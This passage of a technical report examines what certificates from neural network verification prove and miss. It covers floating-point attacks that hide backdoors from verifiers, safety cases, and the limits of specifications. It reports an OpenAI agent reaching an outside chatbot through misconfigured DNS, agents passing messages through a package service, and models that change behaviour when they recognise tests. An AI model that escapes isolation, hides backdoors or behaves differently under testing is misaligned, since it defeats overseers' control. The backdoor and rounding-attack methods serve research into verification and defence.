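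The first assumption is the most fragile. If the rest of the transcript can change the next state's probabilities by a total of 0.01, Baheri and Wei's correction can add 25 percentage points to the bound over 50 calls. Their confidence formula also needs a lot of data. Keeping the risk below 5% over 50 risky calls means that each call's risk must be at most about 0.1%. To establish this limit with 95% confidence overall for ten combinations of state and call, each with two possible results, the formula requires about three million logged examples of each combination, even if none caused harm. An exact binomial bound would need about 5,300. The filter can avoid the need for this data by forbidding the risky calls, but that makes the agent less useful.

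This certificate covers the filter and the tools but gives no evidence about the trained network's behaviour. A barrier on the network's internal activations would come closer to providing such evidence. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns such a barrier and uses it to steer a language model's responses, but disclaims any worst-case guarantee. The training data cover only a tiny part of the possible activations and texts. Even where the learned barrier rates an activation as safe, later layers and token sampling can still produce unsafe text.

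## What a certificate assumes about the specification and the running system

A dual certificate proves a statement about a mathematical function. Anyone who relies on it in practice also assumes that the running system computes that function and that the specification describes the behaviour people care about, and the certificate's multipliers provide no evidence for either assumption.

### How the running network differs from the proved one

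Verifiers usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, so between about 17 million and 34 million it can represent only even whole numbers.

Rounding error can break the specification in the running example. Suppose someone changes the network to add B = 16,777,218 to its output and then subtract B again. In exact arithmetic the function is the same, so a certificate that the output never exceeds 1.2 still applies. For the input (1, 1), the output should be 1. But float32 cannot represent 1 + B = 16,777,219, and the standard rounding rule gives 16,777,220. Subtracting B then leaves 2, which is above the certified limit of 1.2.

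The order of operations also matters, since software that computed B − B first would get the right answer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that fast methods for convolutions, the sums that image networks compute over patches of pixels, produce different outputs depending on the optimisation. On graphics processors, the order depends on the kernel, the low-level routine that carries out an operation, and can change from one run to the next. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of networks that someone else runs, attributes such variation partly to how software merges kernels and schedules work.

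Deployment often changes the weights as well, for example through quantisation, which stores them with fewer digits to save memory. The running example has four weights, all 1 or −1. If quantisation changes each weight by up to 5%, the output can reach 1.155 and the specification still holds. With changes of up to 10%, the output can reach 1.32.

Preprocessing can change the set of inputs that a certificate covers. Many image networks subtract one constant from each pixel value and divide by another. If the divisor is 0.25, a pixel change of 0.1 becomes a change of 0.4 in the normalized input. A certificate for changes of up to 0.1 in the normalized input therefore covers only a quarter of the intended pixel range.

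### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier built on a general-purpose optimisation solver, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They started with images for which MIPVerify had certified a network as robust, and dimmed each one until it only just passed. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added random changes of about 0.0000002 per pixel until the software running the network gave a wrong answer.

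The test paired each of 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five ways the PyTorch library can compute a convolution. The attack refuted the certificate in 82 of the 320 combinations. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

This attack failed against CROWN because CROWN's bounds are loose. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to make CROWN issue false certificates. Verifiers often merge layers whose ReLUs are always on, which changes the rounding, and the researchers chose weights for which this difference decided the label. All five implementations misclassified inputs that CROWN had certified as safe.

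Someone who supplies the weights can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) hid a backdoor, a rule activated by a chosen input pattern, in an MNIST classifier. The backdoor depends on a neuron that computes 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solver used by the verifier MIPVerify loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0, so MIPVerify treats the backdoor as permanently off.

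The network had a backdoor that shifted every label by one when the top-left pixel was above 0.05, so that a 3 became a 4. The input set allowed each pixel to change by 0.1, so an attacker could trigger the backdoor on any image and the true robust error was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

Later backdoors need no special input. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes an attack triggered by the computing environment, such as summation order or arithmetic precision. The same weights can then behave well on an auditor's machine and badly on the one that serves users.

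Murray also attacked a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast the margin between the top label's score and another label's can change as the input changes. If the margin is greater than Lε for every other label, no change of length ε or less can alter the label. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer, much like adding and subtracting B above. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but a search found wrongly labelled images within the certified distance of 24 of them. For a CIFAR-10 network changed in the same way, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

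On the original networks, the same search refuted no certificates at the usual distances. False certificates existed only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in length. Rounding is therefore a minor concern in these tests if the network comes from a trusted developer, but it is a serious concern when the supplier might cheat. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the two cases.

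### Allowing for rounding in the proof

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger input set than necessary cannot be relied on to cover rounding error, because nothing keeps the error within the chosen margin and an adversary can increase the error.

Outward rounding is more reliable. The verifier rounds every upper limit up and every lower limit down, so its own rounding can only loosen the bound. The bound still applies only to the network in exact arithmetic. To cover the running network, the verifier must also add the largest error that each of the network's operations can introduce. In the altered running example, adding B can introduce an error of up to 1, so the certified limit rises from 1 to 2, and the network does reach 2. These error limits depend on how the software computes each layer, so Jia and Rinard recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations their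 results cover.

Safe dual bounds correct a different error. Solvers return multipliers that satisfy the dual's conditions only approximately, and the bound they report may then be too low. In the running example, the inequality x2 + v ≤ 1 with a multiplier of 1 proves that y = x2 + v is at most 1. Suppose a solver returns 0.999 and reports a bound of 0.999, which is false. Since x2 and v are each at most 1, the correct calculation is

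y = 0.999(x2 + v) + 0.001(x2 + v) ≤ 0.999 + 0.002 = 1.001.

*Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming* shows how to make corrections of this general kind with little computation by using directed rounding, provided that every variable has limits of reasonable size. The correction described earlier, which Ataei applies to attention heads, is of this kind. It works for any multipliers, so Ataei could stop the solver early on GPT-2, which cut the solving time to a fifth. The resulting bound is valid for the head in exact arithmetic, so a deployed GPT-2 would need a separate allowance for rounding.

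Murray's method includes such an allowance. It starts from the margin that the float32 network computes for an input x and subtracts three amounts:

1. the largest possible rounding error at x, which gives a lower limit on the exact margin there;
2. Lε, which extends this limit to the exact margin at every input within ε of x;
3. the largest possible rounding error at any of those inputs, which gives a lower limit on the margin that the running network computes.

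If the result is positive for every other label, the running network cannot change its answer. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the format. Before deployment, engineers can tighten the allowance by running the network in a more precise format and measuring the differences.

The table shows the share of test images that each network classifies correctly and each tool certifies. GPUPoly is an earlier bound-propagation tool that also accounts for rounding.

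| Dataset | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The comparison overstates GPUPoly's float32 performance because it counts only part of the tool's rounding allowance. GPUPoly adds an error term to every product in its analysis, and these terms compound through the layers, while Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final margin. Neither tool lost any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a significant limit because many deployed networks use 16 bits or fewer.

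Murray proved the theory with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is a separate Python program without such a proof. The theory also assumes standard rounding and does not cover merged operations or hardware-specific kernels.

A checker that uses exact arithmetic, such as the one by Desmartin and colleagues, makes no rounding errors. But even a perfect check of an exact-arithmetic proof only establishes a fact about the network computed in exact arithmetic, and Murray's attack succeeded against a certifier of this kind. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that runs networks exactly.

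Quantising a network before verification can ensure that the verifier and the running network compute the same function, whatever the order of operations. Suppose every weight and activation is a multiple of 1/16. Every product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is every sum of products. If the software's error is always below 1/512, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value. This approach still assumes that the error stays below that limit, and the designers have to accept a coarser network.

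Zombori and colleagues suggest a defence against their own backdoor that takes less computation. It randomly changes every weight by up to one part in a billion, so the two huge weights no longer cancel. This permanently disables the backdoor about half of the time. In a case where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of the test images. The defence targets one attack, and they expect that other attacks are possible.

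### Matching the certificate to the deployed system

Even a proof that allows for rounding doesn't apply if the operator runs a different network. As a safeguard, the certificate can include a cryptographic hash of the weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. If the hash of the deployed weights matches, nobody has retrained, pruned or quantised them since certification.

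Even if the hash matches, the reader must trust that the server loads this file and that the surrounding software computes the certified function. A backdoor that responds to the computing environment would pass the hash check, because its weights never change. The hash could also cover the preprocessing code and the numerical libraries, but the proof would then have to describe how they behave. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, standard exchange formats such as ONNX lack the necessary detail. Some researchers instead write the network as a C program and verify the program. Murray reports that the networks in one such benchmark have up to 170,000 parameters, and that existing tools solve few of its problems.

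*TAO* checks the computation itself, accepting a result if each operation's output is within a tolerance of its expected value. When two parties disagree, they use a tree of hashes to trace the dispute to one operation, which takes little computation to recheck. The protocol works with ordinary kernels and needs no special hardware. The tolerances are based partly on typical errors from past runs, so a certificate would need enough slack to cover every deviation that the protocol accepts.

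### From pixel changes to harmful instructions

The second assumption is that the specification captures what people want from the network. "Every image within 0.1 per pixel of this photograph gets the same label" is precise, but it stands in for a vaguer wish that images which look the same get the same label. Moving the photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by more than 0.1, which puts the new image outside the input set even though people would see no difference. The specification also holds if the network gives every image in the set the same wrong label.

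The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance have inputs with a clear physical meaning. Each network receives the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Under one standard specification, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is almost straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching fast.

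Engineers can write this rule as a few inequalities, but it is much narrower than "the aircraft never collide". It doesn't cover an aircraft 1,400 feet away, and it doesn't require the recommended turn to work. The inputs are also measurements, which imperfect sensors can disturb, as Isac and colleagues note. If the other aircraft is 1,750 feet away but the sensor reports 1,900, the network may output "clear of conflict" without violating the certified rule.

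The specification "gives no harmful instructions" has no comparable set of variables. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that this problem affects most of the AI threats people worry about. A chatbot's response might end up on social media or in a political speech, and its designers cannot predict whose beliefs it will affect. True statements and real photographs can also mislead out of context, so even an expert may be unable to define misinformation precisely.

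Biological harm is similarly hard to formalise. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person might require simulating a human body for years. The essay compares this with a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also describes such modelling as far beyond current science.

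A commenter on the essay objected that some of the proposals it criticises require much less. One example is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its specification could list the forbidden sequences exactly, so nobody would have to predict what any of them does to a body. But the guarantee would then cover only the listed pathogens, and somebody would still have to decide how similar a sequence must be to count as a match.

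### Specifications that come from another network

People can train a classifier to recognise harmful outputs instead of defining them. Verifiers can then treat the original network and the classifier as one larger network and prove that the classifier's score stays below a threshold. The proof covers only the score, so any harmful output that the classifier misses counts as acceptable.

For a probability, the error appears as a separate term:

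chance of harm ≤ chance of a flagged output + chance of a harmful output that is not flagged.

A certificate can bound how often the classifier flags an output, but not how often it misses a harmful one. Suppose a certificate proves that the classifier flags at most 0.1% of outputs, and human reviewers find unflagged harm in 0.5% of outputs for ordinary users. The estimated rate of harmful outputs for those users is then at most 0.6%. An attacker who finds a weakness in the classifier could make nearly every output harmful and unflagged without invalidating the certificate. Training the network against the classifier carries a similar risk, since it can reward outputs that exploit the classifier's mistakes.

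Simple handwritten rules have the same weakness. In the test of Llama 3.2 described earlier, the oracle flagged responses that contained one of three chemical names. A response that misspelled the name or described the substance indirectly would have passed.

A generator, a network that produces artificial examples, can define the input set in the same way. Engineers might train one to produce street scenes in fog, then certify another network on everything the generator can output. The proof does not cover real scenes that the generator cannot reproduce. In the running example, suppose a generator turns each number t between 0 and 1 into the input (t, 1 − t). The larger coordinate is always at least 0.5, so a verifier could prove that y ≥ 0.5 for every generated input. But an attacker could use the real input (0.1, 0.2), which the generator cannot produce and for which the output is 0.2.

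Ordinary input sets have this limitation too, but engineers can sometimes ensure that inputs stay within them. A program can easily reject any input outside the unit square, but it cannot easily check whether a camera image is within 0.1 per pixel of the undisturbed image, which is not available. A verifier can instead certify each new image as it arrives, which Murray's method did in 2 to 16 milliseconds. Such a certificate shows that small changes to the image would not change its label, but not that the label is correct.

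### Justifying a class of distributions

Applying a guarantee for a class of distributions to a real population requires evidence that the population belongs to the class. In the running example, the 25% limit on the chance that y ≥ 0.8 required each coordinate to average at most 0.1. Suppose engineers collect 10,000 independent inputs and each coordinate averages 0.08 in the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, both true averages are at most 0.0963 with 99% confidence, so the 25% limit holds with the same confidence. With the same sample averages from only 1,000 inputs, the upper limit on each true average would be 0.131, and the certificate would prove only a 33% limit on the chance that y ≥ 0.8.

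This calculation assumes that the sample is drawn independently from the population that will use the system. Logs from one week or one group of customers may not meet that condition, and a larger sample from the same source would not fix the problem.

Inputs in deployment can fall outside the assumed class of distributions in several ways. For example, if the averages of x1 and x2 both rise to 0.3, the limit rises to 75%. The certificate's function, (x1 + x2)/0.8, is still valid for every input in the unit square, so engineers can re-estimate its average from recent inputs without repeating the verification. But they can detect the change only after the new inputs arrive.

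The failure is worse when inputs fall outside the input set. Suppose a faulty sensor reports (0.9, −0.7) half of the time and (−0.7, 0.9) otherwise. Both coordinates average 0.1, which looks normal, but the output is always 0.9, which is unacceptable. The proof relied on the output never exceeding x1 + x2, which is true only if neither coordinate is negative. Here x1 + x2 is 0.2. A range check on the inputs would catch this fault.

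A system can also stay inside the class and still serve some users badly. If a tenth of users always send (1, 0) and the rest send (0, 0), both averages are within the limit and the overall failure rate is 10%, but that tenth gets an unacceptable output every time. A guarantee for them would need a class that describes their inputs separately.

### Narrow properties that are still worth proving

The software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing shows what a narrow guarantee can contribute. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the hardware, the atmosphere or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If those proportions applied,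 removing every software fault would lower the chance of failure from about 50% to 40%. The essay uses the case to show how much such proofs leave out, but a reduction of ten percentage points would still be very valuable to engineers.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the verification proponents whom the essay criticises argues that designers can build systems so that their safety is verifiable. Another commenter, who also favours software that carries its own proofs, finds the proposals wildly unrealistic. They disagree mostly about how much of the danger narrow, verifiable properties can capture.

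The ACAS Xu rule addresses one specific danger, that the network advises "clear of conflict" as another aircraft approaches head-on. This would be a serious fault whatever the rest of the system did. The proof covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated region, including ones that engineers would never try in a flight test or simulation. They can rule out the fault, up to rounding and sensor error, without first defining safe flight.

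## What a certificate can contribute to a safety case

A certificate proves one statement about one network. People deciding whether to switch on a system also need an argument that connects this statement to a possible harm, and many industries write such arguments down as safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

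### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this heater will not start a fire". Engineers divide the claim into smaller ones and explain why these together are enough to establish it. Evidence such as a test report, a calculation or a proof supports the smallest claims. Reviewers look for reasons a claim could be false despite its evidence, and the engineers have to answer them.

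Engineers begin by listing hazards, which are potential sources of harm. They then assess and reduce the risk from each, and decide how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues stress that this work should continue from the first design until the system is retired. Otherwise a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve a decision somebody has already made.

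They also criticise a published template for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The template places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence establishes it. Someone who files a valid dual certificate directly under "the system is safe" makes the same mistake.

### A worked fragment

Suppose the network in the running example controls a heater. Two thermostats each request between 0 and 1 kilowatt, and the network outputs the larger request. The heater can start a fire if it delivers more than 1.2 kilowatts, so the main claim of the safety case is that it never does.

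The certificate described earlier, the inequality v ≤ 1 − x2 with a multiplier of 1, proves that y never exceeds 1. This leaves a margin of 0.2 kilowatts for errors the certificate doesn't cover. If rounding adds at most 0.001 to the output, and the heater delivers at most 10% more than the controller commands, the delivered power is at most 1.1 × 1.001, or about 1.10 kilowatts.

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
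|---|---|---|
| The heater is safe up to 1.2 kilowatts | Tests of the heater and nearby materials | Did anyone test it with a blocked vent? |
| Both requests lie between 0 and 1 when they reach the network | Proof or review of the code that clips them | What does that code do with an invalid number? |
| In exact arithmetic, y never exceeds 1 | The dual certificate and an independent checker's result | Does the checker have a bug? |
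| Rounding adds at most 0.001 | Error analysis for the installed software and chip | Has an update changed the order of operations? |
| The controller runs the certified weights | A hash check at every start | Can the weights change in memory later? |
| The heater delivers at most 10% more than the command | Calibration measurements | Does the error grow with age? |
| Nothing else can power the heater | Wiring plans and an inspection | Could a short circuit bypass the controller? |

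The certificate supports only the third claim, which concerns the network's limit. Suppose the reviewers think each of the other six claims has a 1% chance of being wrong. If ordinary testing left a 5% chance that the third claim is wrong, the chance of at least one false claim would be at most 11%. A certificate that almost eliminates the 5% lowers this bound to about 6%. A better proof would then reduce the risk very little, and the engineers could reduce it more by checking the other claims, for example by inspecting the wiring.

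A simpler way to support the third claim is to add one line of code that caps every command at 1 kilowatt, which would guarantee the limit for a network of any size. A certificate is more useful when no simple cap can enforce the property. For example, a program that sees only a disturbed photograph can't tell which label the original would have received, so it can't correct a label that the disturbance changed. A certificate is also useful when overriding the network would be dangerous.

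### Keeping evidence attached to the right network

Developers may replace a model every week, and each new version can invalidate part of the safety case. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes storing each piece of evidence as a record that software can read. The record names and describes the property and gives the metric and its value. It also links to the evidence, with a hash of the model, and gives the context in which the result holds, such as the dataset and software version. A release program can then block a model whose records are missing or fall short of the required values. Zhao built a prototype and tried it on a language model that retrieves documents before it answers.

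Such records are useful only if the rules for reading them are sound. Zhao's sample record gives a robustness value of 0.85, which is an image classifier's accuracy under an attack. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, while a certificate would give a lower bound. A release rule that requires "at least 0.8" must therefore specify which kind of bound is required.

Combining records can also overstate the guarantee. If two models with robustness values of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, the first may fail on 20% of inputs and the second on a different 40%. Both are then right on only 40% of inputs, and the vote may be tied on the rest, so the guaranteed value for the pair is 0.4. Zhao suggests the lower of the two robustness values as a conservative value for the pair, which would give 0.6.

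A checker can sometimes reuse a dual certificate's multipliers after the network's weights change. If the retrained network has the same shape, the checker recomputes the neurons' limits and applies the old multipliers, which give a valid bound by weak duality. If the new bound is still low enough, nobody has to search for new multipliers.

### What industry standards say

Chemical plants and similar facilities use safety instrumented systems, which bring a process to a safe state when it becomes dangerous. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) reports that the standard for these systems, IEC 61511, does not consider neural networks. Even a perfect certificate would therefore have no place in the standard.

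Fink and colleagues name three newer documents that do address machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. All three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems but don't require them, and the recommendation doesn't make a certificate a complete safety argument.

The aviation and car industries have older frameworks, DO-178C and ISO 26262. Zhao shares their aim of a structured argument based on evidence, but argues that their step-by-step, document-based processes don't suit models that developers update weekly or even daily.

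The newer standards recommend that three kinds of expert write the specification together. A functional safety engineer uses a risk analysis to state what must not happen. A control engineer turns this into a concrete limit, such as a temperature range, and a formal methods expert translates the limit into a form a verifier accepts. Fink and colleagues report that the three often misunderstand one another and usually have to repeat the process several times.

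CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has tried verification on a real industrial controller, a neural network that controls a cooling tower for the Large Hadron Collider by imitating a slower method based on repeated optimisation. Researchers checked selected properties of the network, including whether it can ever set the fan to a speed within a given range. They gave the verifier the claim that no input produces such a speed. A counterexample is the desired result, because it is an input for which the fan reaches the range. If the verifier had proved the claim, a dual certificate could have recorded that the fan never runs at those speeds.

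This property concerns a single pass through the network, so proving it doesn't show that the water stays cool over time. Fink and colleagues describe applying the new standards to CERN's networks as future work. The cooling tower is therefore an example of verification on industrial equipment, but not of a certificate that has passed safety-case review under these standards.

### What frontier developers rely on

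In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) The company described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because the complexity that comes with new capabilities makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

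According to the journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover the training meant to make the model behave as intended, the model's isolation, and the monitoring of its actions. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

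OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company protects models from training to public release. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 covers this in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, OpenAI relies more on alignment and classifiers. After public release, it also investigates suspicious accounts.

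The evidence for these defences comes from tests and observation. Groups of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment, staff replay records of past coding sessions to see how a new model behaves, and outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial auditing. Neither press account mentions a worst-case certificate for a network.

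Published templates also rely on testing. Feakins and colleagues discuss several, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack. They object that in such cases, developers call a system safe because they found no problems before release. Aerospace engineers test how engines withstand bird strikes, but their safety argument also rests on design decisions made throughout development. Certified training would be a design decision of this kind, because it makes a property easier to prove. But the largest complete transformers with such certificates are tiny compared with frontier models, so developers could hardly include one in a frontier model's safety case today.

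### Isolation as a claim that someone could prove

Certifying the isolation around a model is more realistic than certifying the model's behaviour. Suppose engineers label every machine in the isolated cluster 0 and the internet 1. If no permitted connection leads from a 0 to a 1, no chain of connections from the cluster can reach the internet. The labels then form a barrier function, which a checker can verify by looking at each connection once. A route from the cluster to the internet would be the flow that rules out such a barrier.

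An incident on 20 September 2026 illustrates how a certificate can miss a connection left off its list. 日本時事新聞 reports that an OpenAI agent, working on a training task that involved search, sent questions to an outside chatbot through misconfigured DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. A certificate that covered only ordinary web traffic would have been valid but would not have prevented this. If the list had included DNS, no valid labelling would have existed, and the attempt to find one would have exposed the gap.

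A breach in July had a similar cause. A service that supplied software packages also let supposedly separate agents leave messages for one another and gave them a route to the internet. To rule this out, engineers would have had to model every service the agents could reach, including the unintended ways each one could be used.

OpenAI's emergency stop also has a worst-case limit. Its central control system stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the delay comes from temporarily stored permissions. Engineers could try to prove such a limit from the code, but a proof would not have shortened the longest delay in the September incident. Monitoring took up to 15 minutes to notice the agent's behaviour, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job 2.5 hours after that.

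### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying proofs to an AI system's effects on the outside world. In their framework, guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

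The best argument for certificates is that tests may become less informative as models improve. 卜 reports that OpenAI tracks whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass any number of them. A proof that covers every input in a set doesn't have this weakness, because it applies whether or not the model would recognise an input as a test.

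Proofs also reduce the need to trust the developer, who chooses which tests to run and report and may profit from an early release.

If a small gatekeeper controls what a huge network can do, nobody has to prove anything about the network itself. The gatekeeper permits a proposed action only with a proof that the action is acceptable under the world model. Otherwise a simple backup system takes over. The network could supply the proofs itself, as in what Barrett and colleagues call certifiable machine learning, and the gatekeeper would only have to check them. ARIA, a British research funding agency, adopted this kind of design for its Safeguarded AI programme. The cap on the heater is a very simple gatekeeper, and the filter that Baheri and Wei tested on an agent's tool calls is a more elaborate one.

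### The case against, and the replies

Critics object that a proof can be no better than its world model. They point to self-driving cars, where companies have invested heavily and human lives are at stake. Formal verification helps check the onboard software, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. The critics argue that if proofs about physical outcomes were practical, someone would already be selling them.

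Even a perfect world model needs accurate data about the present state of the world. Predicting harms to people could require detailed data about bodies and brains. Google researchers who mapped about one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct errors in the map by hand.

The critics also doubt that outsiders could check the proofs in practice. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the system covered by the proof. Inspectors would need continuing access to the hardware, source code and design documents. Companies may refuse that access, and granting it creates security risks.

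Supporters reply that many of the proposals are much narrower, like the DNA synthesiser described earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area or for a limited time. The objection about access also applies to other evidence, since a user can't confirm that the chatbot is the model that passed the developer's tests.

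In 2024 the critics accepted that AI would help find proofs, but they expected it to help far less with modelling and specification. AI has since become very good at mathematics. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI assembled 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Finding proofs is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was, but engineers still can't use a better theorem prover to find out whether they left DNS out of their model.

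### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement about world models is over whether a cautious approximation is enough. The heater's model contains one physical fact, that the delivered power exceeds the commanded power by at most 10%. This limit may be far from the exact behaviour, but it errs on the safe side, and engineers can measure it. Nobody knows an equally simple limit on the harm from a new virus. A gatekeeper could treat every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous, but it would block most useful research.

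The two sides differ similarly over specifications. The narrow proposals avoid defining harm by restricting what a system can access, which is much easier to define. For example, an AI chip that stops working after a month can be specified precisely. It limits many dangers at once, but it doesn't prevent harm during that month.

The third difference is between proving something about the network and proving something about its gatekeeper. A gatekeeper works well when actions come in a few clear types, such as payments or file deletions, because a rule can refer to the amount or the file. It works badly when the action is a message to a person, because the danger lies in what the message leads that person to do. The gatekeeper would then need a specification of harmful text or a model of the reader. A proof about the language model itself would need the same specification, so using a gatekeeper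 avoids the problem of network size but not that of defining harm.

The supporters' case seems strong for typed actions with a safe backup, while the critics' case seems strong for open-ended conversation. Many agents both take actions and converse, and one that can't transfer money may still persuade an employee to do it.

### Certificates compared with other evidence

Suppose two safeguards check every request to a system, and a dangerous request gets through only if both miss it. Measurements show that each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 1,000. The table shows what we could conclude from different kinds of evidence about the chance that both miss the same request.

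| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming finds no request that gets through | The testers' own attempts all failed | A more skilled attacker may succeed |
| No failure among 10,000 random dangerous requests | A failure rate of at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence | Real requests may come from a different population |
| A heuristic estimate that treats the safeguards as independent | A best guess of one in a million | The safeguards may share a blind spot |
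| A certificate for every distribution with these miss rates | A failure rate of at most 0.1% | The miss rates may change after deployment |
| A certificate for every request in a stated set | No request in the set gets through | The set may leave out requests that matter |

Red-teaming is the only method in the table designed to produce actual failures, and finding one proves that the system can fail. If testers find none, the result is harder to interpret because it depends on their skill and effort.

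Random testing takes many samples when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million, engineers would need about three million independent requests without a failure. The result would not apply to requests chosen by an attacker.

A heuristic estimate is meant to cover rates too low to measure by sampling. It replaces the unknown parts of the system's behaviour with a plausible assumption and calculates what follows. The assumption here is that the two safeguards miss requests independently. If they both miss the same requests, the true rate is one in 1,000, a thousand times the estimate.

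A heuristic estimate of a neural network's chance of failure might assume that an internal score follows a bell curve. Suppose the network fails when this score is at least five standard deviations above its mean. Under the bell curve, the chance of failure is about one in 3.5 million. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, it could be as high as one in 26. A certificate of that upper bound is valid for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, but it may be far too pessimistic. The heuristic estimate may be close to the truth, but it isn't a bound in either direction, because data near the middle of the curve are weak evidence about its far end.

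For this reason, a heuristic estimate is better suited to choosing where to look for failures than to supporting a claim that a failure rate is below a limit. If one of two designs has a much higher estimate, engineers can have the red team test that design first. A safety case could still cite the estimate if it states the assumption as a claim and gives separate evidence for it.

A certificate for every request in a set gives the strongest conclusion but is the hardest to obtain. Here it would have to cover each request that either safeguard misses. If one such request gets past both safeguards, no such certificate exists, but the other methods can still give some information about how often this happens.

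### Why a failed certification is not a sign of danger

A sound verifier that fails to certify a network has proved nothing about it, as the running example and the adversarially trained MNIST networks showed. A failure should worry a reviewer more if the verifier usually certifies good networks, meaning those that meet the specification. Suppose 90% of the networks that reach a reviewer are good. If the verifier can certify only 1% of those, a failure lowers the chance that a given network is good from 90% to 89.9%. Large models are roughly in this position, because almost every attempt to certify them would fail. But if the verifier can certify 99% of good networks, a failure lowers the chance to about 8%, and the reviewer should suspect a real fault.

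A reviewer who treats every uncertified network as unsafe may make a system less safe. Certified training can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs, as it did on CIFAR-10. If attacks are rare where the classifier will be used, the certified network could cause more accidents than the uncertified one.

When an attempt at certification fails, engineers can run the real network on the input where the relaxed network broke the specification. If the real network also breaks it, that input is a counterexample and direct evidence of a fault. In the running example, the real output at that point is only 1, so the violation came from the relaxation, and whether the network meets the specification is still unknown. A safety case should therefore record "unknown" and "violated" as different results.
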